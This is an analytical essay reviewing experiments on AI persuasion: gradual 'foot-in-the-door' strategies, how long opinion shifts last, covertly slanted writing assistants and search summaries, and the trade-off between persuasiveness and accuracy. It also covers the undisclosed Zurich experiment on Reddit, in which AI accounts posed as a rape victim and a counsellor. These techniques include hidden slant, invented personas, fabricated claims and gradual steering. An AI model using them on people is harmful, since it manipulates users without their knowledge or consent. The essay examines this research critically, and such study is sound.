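Catharine Beecher admired reformers who started with the points easiest to win and asked for more as public opinion moved. An AI could follow the same plan with one person, arguing for a modest change this week and a bigger one next week. That might work better than asking for everything at once if people dismiss positions too far from their own, or if agreeing to something small makes them more willing to agree to something large. Either way, the plan works only if enough of each small change lasts until the next conversation.

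### Why a small request might work better

*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) summarises social judgment theory, which holds that people compare a persuasive message with what they already think. Positions close to their own fall in the latitude of acceptance, distant ones fall in the latitude of rejection, and those in between fall in a zone of non-commitment. A message changes little if it is very close to someone's own view, because they nearly agree already, or if it falls in the latitude of rejection. According to the theory, a persuader does best with a message between these two. With someone who eats meat every day, that might mean arguing for one meatless day a week without mentioning veganism.

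The theory doesn't specify how wide these zones are. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* suggests treating a person's opinion as a bell curve, with acceptance reaching two standard deviations from the centre and rejection starting at three. This is a convenient assumption for a mathematical model rather than a measurement.

The foot-in-the-door effect is a separate reason to start small. People who have agreed to a minor request tend to be more likely to agree to a larger one later, perhaps because they now see themselves as supporters of the cause. This explanation depends on agreement changing how people see themselves, whereas social judgment theory favors small requests because people can accept them with the views they already hold.

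The bounded-confidence model expresses the idea of a rejection zone as a formula. Let x be a person's view and y the position the persuader argues for, both on a 0 to 100 scale. If the gap between them is below a threshold, the person's view moves to x + m(y − x), where m is the share of the gap that the person closes. If the gap is larger, the view does not change.

Suppose someone starts at 20, closes 30% of any gap they are willing to consider (m = 0.3), and has a threshold of 30. An argument for 90 is 70 points away, so it does nothing, however often they hear it. Three smaller arguments in turn do much better:

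| Position argued for | Gap | New view |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 55 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| 65 | 29.2 | 44.5 |

Without the threshold, the blunt persuader would move the person further. The argument for 90 would take the person to 41 after one hearing and about 66 after three, while the three smaller arguments would still take them to 44.5. In this model, small steps are better only if people ignore distant positions.

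### Do the people furthest away move least?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who opposed a policy moved by 15.2 points when an AI argued for it outright, compared with an average of 9.4. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, they moved by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for everyone. These effects are differences from a control group, so regression to the mean doesn't explain them. With a low threshold, opponents should hardly have responded to such direct argument.

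In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% of opponents who talked with human persuaders.

Opponents may have moved further because they had more room on the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that opponents in the British experiments started at an average of 25, the whole sample started at an average of 50, and the AI was arguing for 100. The opponents' shift of 15.2 points would then have closed 20% of their 75-point gap, and the whole sample's shift of 9.4 points would have closed 19% of its 50-point gap. In that case, opponents would have been about as open to persuasion as the sample as a whole.

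*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) tested a chatbot that corrected people's misconceptions about money. The chatbot was about equally effective whether people had held the misconception weakly or strongly, once the analysis adjusted for how much each person's belief could change.

Opponents have more room to move, which explains why they might shift more than average, but not why they would shift at all if the threshold were low. Someone at 25 with a threshold of 30 would ignore any position above 55, and the British AIs argued for full support.

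A defender of the theory could reply that people don't hear a nine-minute conversation as a single demand far from their own view. A direct argument could itself contain small steps. An AI arguing for a new railway might begin by pointing out that existing trains are overcrowded, which an opponent can accept, and build from there. People may also have a narrow rejection zone for a policy they have barely thought about and a much wider one for their deepest convictions. Velez and Liu's experiments are relevant to this second point because participants chose the issue themselves. A civil paragraph against their position still lowered their agreement with it by half a point on a seven-point scale.

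Some evidence does fit a rejection zone. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, participants chatted with an AI for three minutes before saying whether they supported the proposal. When the AI's position went against a participant's own party, its effect on the share of people taking its side was about six percentage points smaller. But the researchers had not expected this difference, their pilot had pointed in the opposite direction, and the result was not significant after correction when they looked separately at AIs with and without instructions to argue. They want to see it replicated before treating it as established.

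None of these experiments randomly varied how extreme the AI's position was. Aldahoul and colleagues randomised which side the AI took and whether it had instructions to argue for that side, but not how big a change it argued for. Researchers could test this directly by assigning some meat eaters to an AI that argues for one meatless day a week and others to an AI that argues for veganism, then asking everyone the same questions about meat.

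Testing the foot-in-the-door effect requires comparing people who hear a small request before a large one with people who hear only the large one. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one AI could ask for a small commitment first. It collected many signatures, but it could also use several other techniques, so the result doesn't show whether the small request helped. Participants' ratings don't isolate the effect either. In the charity experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers for building up commitments step by step, although the researchers had told it only to explain what a donation achieves. People also rated the AI higher on every other technique, so the ratings may just reflect that it had convinced them.

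### How long a change lasts

A persuader who works in stages needs the early gains to hold. The AI experiments with later surveys give very different answers about whether they do:

| Subject | Time until the later survey | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own conspiracy theory | 2 months | About all of it |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 weeks | 49% |
| Moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 59% and 74%, on two scores |
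| Prejudice against immigrants, after deep canvassing | 5 weeks | Most of it |
| Lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | About 40% |
| British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Election candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| British policies, in the comparison with experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |

The studies used different delays and calculated the shares differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But changes in opinions about policies and candidates have faded faster than changes in belief in conspiracy theories, at least in the original study. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* also found that its corrections of factual errors were still present after ten days.

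One reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a political debate. Another may be that the two kinds of opinion work differently. Someone might believe the moon landing was faked because the flag appears to wave in a vacuum. Once they learn that a rod held the flag up, it stops being evidence for them unless they forget the explanation. An opinion about a railway combines many considerations, such as cost, speed, noise and who benefits. An AI can bring the advantages to mind for an afternoon. Later the person may still accept everything the AI said about journey times, but they are thinking about the cost again too, and their overall opinion drifts back.

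This explanation doesn't fit every row. False claims that Jews control world events concern matters of fact, yet half of the effect on belief in them had faded within five weeks. Prejudice against immigrants isn't a factual belief, yet most of the reduction in it lasted. The conversations also differed in method, so the subject may not explain why one effect lasted better than the other. A better comparison would follow the same people's factual beliefs and policy opinions after the same conversation.

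The fading also seems to slow down. If policy effects kept falling by 60% every month, only 1% would remain after five months. In the comparison with experts, 14% remained after five to ten months, though the uncertainty in the later estimate alone means the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Perhaps most people return to their old opinion within weeks while a few keep the new one, but we can't tell from the averages.

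*AI out-persuades expert humans* found no sign that the AI's effects faded faster than the human persuaders' effects. The AI kept 14% of its effect, compared with only 5% for the humans. Faster fading was plausible because the AI's long, fast replies might have left people less time to think critically than the humans' short ones did, and opinions formed with less thought tend to fade sooner. Gradualists might similarly expect changes that people reach slowly, or by their own reasoning, to last longer.

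*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) is more encouraging for the idea that change builds gradually. Participants who argued for their own side while an AI laid out the opposing case gained empathy for their opponents straight away. Those who had to come up with arguments for the side they disagreed with seemed to get better at seeing the other perspective only later, but the improvement may have lasted longer. The study was too small to support strong claims, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out between sessions. It also concerned how people saw their opponents, which can improve while their own opinions stay the same.

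### Several conversations over several weeks

Fading can ruin a plan that depends on small steps. Suppose the person in the worked example keeps only 40% of each shift by the next month's conversation. The first argument moves them from 20 to 27.5, but a month later they have fallen to 23. The next argument, for 55, is now 32 points away, so they ignore it.

A more careful persuader could always argue for a position just inside the threshold and gain nearly nine points each time. But soon each conversation would only replace what had faded since the last one, with the person's view rising to about 35 after each conversation and falling to about 26 before the next. Meeting every week would leave less time for fading, and any permanent part of the change could still accumulate. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the effects of real conversations accumulate or level off.

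*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in design to testing this question. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults talked with an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation) and the same one of four models throughout. The conversations were gradual only in that they were spread over time. The researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and never to let the participant change the subject, and on-screen prompts encouraged participants to challenge the AI.

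*Talk2AI* presents a dataset for other researchers to analyse and doesn't report whether the changes built up. The data could show whether people's confidence in their arguments fell from week to week, but the cause would be uncertain because there was no control group and no group had only one conversation. Participants also didn't rate their agreement with a position before the first chat. After each session they said how convinced they were of their "initial arguments", which by the fourth week could mean that day's arguments or the ones from the first week. They also estimated how much the conversation had changed their opinion, which people may judge badly.

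Drop-out is another problem, since fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. People who found the AI's objections tiresome had reason to leave, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to listen.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested whether repeated conversations with an AI improve people's ability to spot misinformation. Participants discussed news items with an AI in three sessions, two weeks apart. They said whether they thought an item was genuine, and the AI questioned their reasoning and offered evidence for or against the item, over about nine turns. Across 7,203 conversations, the AI lowered belief in misinformation, but participants gained no lasting ability to spot it themselves. Similarly, in the follow-up after Charlie Kirk's killing, arguing against one conspiracy theory did not protect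 people against the next. Repeated corrections of the same belief may still add up, but neither study tested this.

Repetition can have an effect without any argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, each time seeing the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and interacting with it made their own judgments more biased. They had no long-held views about the faces, so they probably changed their answers more easily than they would on a moral or political question.

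### Opinions that shift while people write

An AI can also influence people while it seems to be only helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour the view that social media is either good or bad.

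The assistant tended to go along with people who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to steer it back to its assigned view. Participants could press a key to accept the assistant's suggested text, or ignore it. They then answered a survey about social media. The main question did not come straight after the writing task, so that the study's purpose would be less obvious. Both the posts and the survey answers leaned towards the assistant's view. The researchers had chosen the topic because few people have entrenched opinions on it.

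Later experiments used more divisive issues. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested biased suggestions with 2,582 people, and a majority did not notice the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* covers the version published in March 2026, whose topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. People who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A disclaimer about possible mistakes did not protect them from the shift.

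Half a point on that scale equals about 12 points out of 100, more than the average effect of the British policy conversations, which used open argument. The issues, countries and scales differed, so this doesn't show that a writing assistant is more persuasive than a debate. But the effect is large for essay help that most people thought was balanced.

The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, so it can't be due only to people persuading themselves by writing the AI's words as their own, much as the foot-in-the-door effect would suggest. These people had still read the suggestions, which contained reasons. One suggestion completed a sentence about the death penalty by saying that it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People therefore still received an argument, but in fragments and from an assistant that wasn't presented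 as an opponent.

Search engines can have a similar influence. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw a slanted AI summary among their search results moved towards its position on four debated topics, compared with people who saw no summary. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

In all these studies, the researchers had given the AI a slant. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether models that already lean left or right shift people's views without being told to. They picked models whose answers to political surveys leaned one way on a topic, then told some to argue for that side and others only to stay on the subject. Participants did not know which instructions their model had received. The models told only to stay on the subject had an effect of −0.2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable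 from zero and precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. The models told to argue had an effect 10.6 points larger.

Aldahoul and colleagues point out that people keep returning to the same assistant, so a shift too small to detect in one chat might grow over many. Their participants had only one conversation on each topic, so this remains an open question. A model with no instructions may not push consistently enough for small shifts to add up. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a motion with an AI whose view started far from their own. By the end, the average gap had fallen from about 3.5 points to 1.7 on a five-point scale, mostly because the AI had moved towards them.

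## What does each approach risk?

Most people who used the slanted writing assistants did not notice the slant. An AI that argues openly can't hide which side it is on in the same way, but its claims may be false. An AI that only asks questions makes few claims that could be false, but people may not realise it is trying to change their minds.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* checked 466,769 claims that AIs made to British participants. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and the study counted anything above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of the claims were accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.84.

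Accuracy was lower when the researchers told the most persuasive models to use information, the strategy that changed opinions most:

| Model | Accurate claims, information strategy | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, newer version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The newer GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

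In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, more than most people could look up during a nine-minute chat, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives between six and seven false claims in a highly persuasive conversation and about one in a typical conversation.

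LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. That was the general pattern, but one training method didn't fit it. When the researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion barely changed. Having a second model choose the most persuasive draft reply lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, which fits the pattern.

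### Do false claims persuade better?

False claims might make an AI more persuasive, because it can invent whatever evidence best suits the listener. Or they might be a by-product of asking the AI for a lot of evidence, if it runs out of good facts and keeps making claims.

The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information strategy. Persuasion fell by an estimated 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

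This is a weak test because the instruction hardly changed how often the model made false claims. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is half a claim. Even if a false claim were worth twice the usual 0.30 points, replacing half a true claim with half a false one would add only 0.15 points, far too little to detect. The experiment shows that telling this model to lie didn't help it much, but not that a really effective lie would be no better than the truth.

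The researchers also compared all the conditions in each study and found that, controlling for the total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product. If so, a developer could remove many of them without making the AI much less persuasive. A campaign that cared only about votes would still have little reason to pay for fact-checking.

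### Why the conspiracy conversations were more accurate

In the 2024 conspiracy study, nearly every claim the fact-checker examined was true. The most likely reason for the contrast with the British experiments is that the AI in the conspiracy study nearly always argued for a true conclusion, on subjects that investigators and journalists had already covered in detail. In the British experiments, the AI had to defend whichever position it was given, and good evidence may have been scarce for some positions.

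The breaking-news experiments fit this explanation, since Gemini sometimes denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered, an event too recent for its training.

Differences in how the studies measured accuracy may also explain part of the gap. One person checked a small sample of the conspiracy conversations, while a model rated every claim in the British ones. The studies also used different AIs to persuade people. A fairer test would have one model argue for both true and false conclusions under the same instructions, and have the same people check its claims. Without such a test, the near-perfect score from the conspiracy study is a poor guide to how accurate a campaign's chatbot would be.

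Checking each claim also misses what the AI leaves out. A chatbot arguing for a new railway could list ten real benefits and never mention the cost.

### Questions can weaken true beliefs

The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* only asked questions, so Meyer and colleagues worried less about misinformation than about misuse. They warned that an AI could lead people to question their political beliefs, or could weaken belief in true claims, at least for a while.

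Their evidence for this is limited, because the fall in confidence they found in ordinary beliefs about food may have been regression to the mean. The danger is still plausible. A chatbot might ask a parent how they know that a vaccine is safe, whether they have read the trials themselves, and what doubts they have had. Most parents reasonably rely on their doctor and couldn't explain the evidence in detail. They might come away less confident without having learned anything bad about the vaccine, and a doctor trying to restore their confidence would have no false claim to correct.

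Questions could also strengthen a false belief. Among some of the most conspiracy-minded participants, estimated belief rose after reflection, though the changes were not statistically significant. Meyer and colleagues thought that reflecting on a theory might make it fit better with such a person's general outlook.

### Which approach leaves people free to decide?

Meyer and colleagues argue that reflection has an ethical advantage because "it respects individual autonomy and avoids manipulation". Participants supply their own reasons and doubts, and the AI neither claims to know better nor overwhelms them with facts. Participants can also conclude that their belief was sound all along.

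A questioner can choose a question for the answer it is likely to produce. Meyer and colleagues say that street epistemology does not aim to persuade, yet the full title of their paper gives the purpose as "to diminish conspiracy theory beliefs". For people who are very confident, they recommend "gradually building doubt" instead of trying to change the whole belief at once. The researchers decided which belief to question and counted a fall in confidence as success. That isn't sinister in a study of conspiracy theories whose participants had agreed to take part. But a person who thinks they are just having a conversation can't object to an aim they don't know about.

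People can recognize an open argument, check it and refuse it. If an AI says that a new railway would save commuters 20 minutes, the listener knows what it is arguing for, can look up the figure, and can say that 20 minutes isn't worth the money. The Hong Kong participants couldn't do this because their chatbot hid which position it was steering them toward. Even a transcript may not reveal the direction, as with the motivational interviews by Argyle and colleagues. Those interviews persuaded few people, though, so the method that was hardest to detect had little persuasive power to abuse.

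A defender of gentle methods could reply that people rarely check an open argument. Someone who receives 22 claims in nine minutes may give in because they can't answer them all, which isn't much of a free decision either. Gentle methods also don't have to be secret. The canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiments told voters which policies they supported, and a patient who sees a therapist about drinking knows what the questions are for. People's freedom to refuse therefore seems to depend more on what they know about the persuader than on how politely it talks.

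### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The experiment, which came to light in 2025, took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view. Accounts run by the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with comments written by AI.

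Their unreviewed summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how this worked. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, so that it would not arrive suspiciously fast. The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of reply:

| Who replied | What the AI had | Comments that earned a delta |
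|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and guesses about its author | 18% |
| AI, generic | The post only | 17% |
| AI, matched to the forum | Training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | | 3% |

To personalise the replies, a model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces its instructions, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent" and that the model therefore need not worry about privacy. According to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed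 to Black Lives Matter.

#### What the results are worth

The researchers' conclusion that AI had surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness is stronger than their evidence supports. They compared the best of 16 drafts with ordinary users' top-level comments, which presumably included some casual remarks. They also dropped the 583 posts that were later deleted, more than half of the total. If none of those posts would have produced a delta, and deletions were spread evenly, the 18% would fall to about 8%. That is still well above the human 3%, though that figure might fall as well. A delta also records only that someone said their view had shifted, not how far or for how long.

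The comparison among the AI replies is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. The success rate was 18% with profiling and 17% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore had little or no detectable benefit, which is consistent with the small gains from personalisation in the British studies.

The researchers also reported that no user raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. This supports their warning that persuasive bots could blend into online communities, and it is also why the people in the experiment could not refuse to take part.

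#### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the importance of the subject justified doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless before posting it. They also called the setting ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views.

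That last point is the researchers' best defence, but the users had asked for arguments under rules that banned undisclosed AI. They had agreed to debate other people, not to be profiled or to read a machine's invented account of being raped. The CMV Mod Team (2025) said in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone.

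Whether disclosure would have made the study unfeasible depends on the research question. Telling people which comments come from bots would make it impossible to measure how well secret bots persuade them. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. If the aim was only to learn whether AI arguments persuade people, labeling the AI's comments need not have ruined the experiment, since studies of AI labels have found that they either had no measurable effect or only partly reduced persuasion.

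The university at first defended the project, though it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. In a reply that the moderators quoted, it called the insights important and the risks "minimal", and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people must be told about even small risks, because taking part in a study is a service to the researchers. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, was concerned about harm to the forum as a whole, because people may stop debating there if they suspect they are arguing with a bot.

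The researchers' summary said the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university later told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The university promised to investigate and to review studies more strictly, including by consulting online communities before researchers experiment on them.

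Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was considering whether to investigate the profiling.

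The AI was using direct argument rather than gentle manipulation. The forum requires every top-level reply to challenge the original post, so everyone could see that the AI's comments were meant to change the poster's mind. The deception was about who was speaking. Readers can know that a comment is trying to persuade them and still be wrong about who wrote it, and a story such as "I am a sexual assault survivor" is persuasive because readers believe a survivor wrote it.

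### Disclosure, truth and false conclusions

One can fairly judge either approach by asking whether the persuader discloses its aim, whether its claims are true, and whether the method would work equally well for a false conclusion.

Direct argument makes an AI's aim easier to see. Even when an AI hides that it is trying to persuade, as the British AIs did, anyone reading its messages can see which policy it favours. An AI that asks questions has to state its aim, because the questions may not reveal it. Stating the aim might make the AI less persuasive, but it shouldn't use questions that work only on people who don't know their purpose.

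An AI that only asks questions is less likely to say something false than one that makes 22 claims. A chatbot that tells personal stories doesn't have this advantage because it may invent them, and a story about an invented friend is harder to check than a false statistic.

Both approaches can lead people to false conclusions as well as true ones. An AI can argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and questions can expose gaps in someone's understanding whether or not the belief is true. Direct argument has a possible safeguard, though. If an AI may use only claims it can support, it should have more trouble arguing that the moon landing was faked than that it happened. It could still mislead people by selecting facts, especially about policies, where there is real evidence on both sides. But a rule against false claims wouldn't restrain the chatbot questioning the parent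 about vaccines, since it never makes any.
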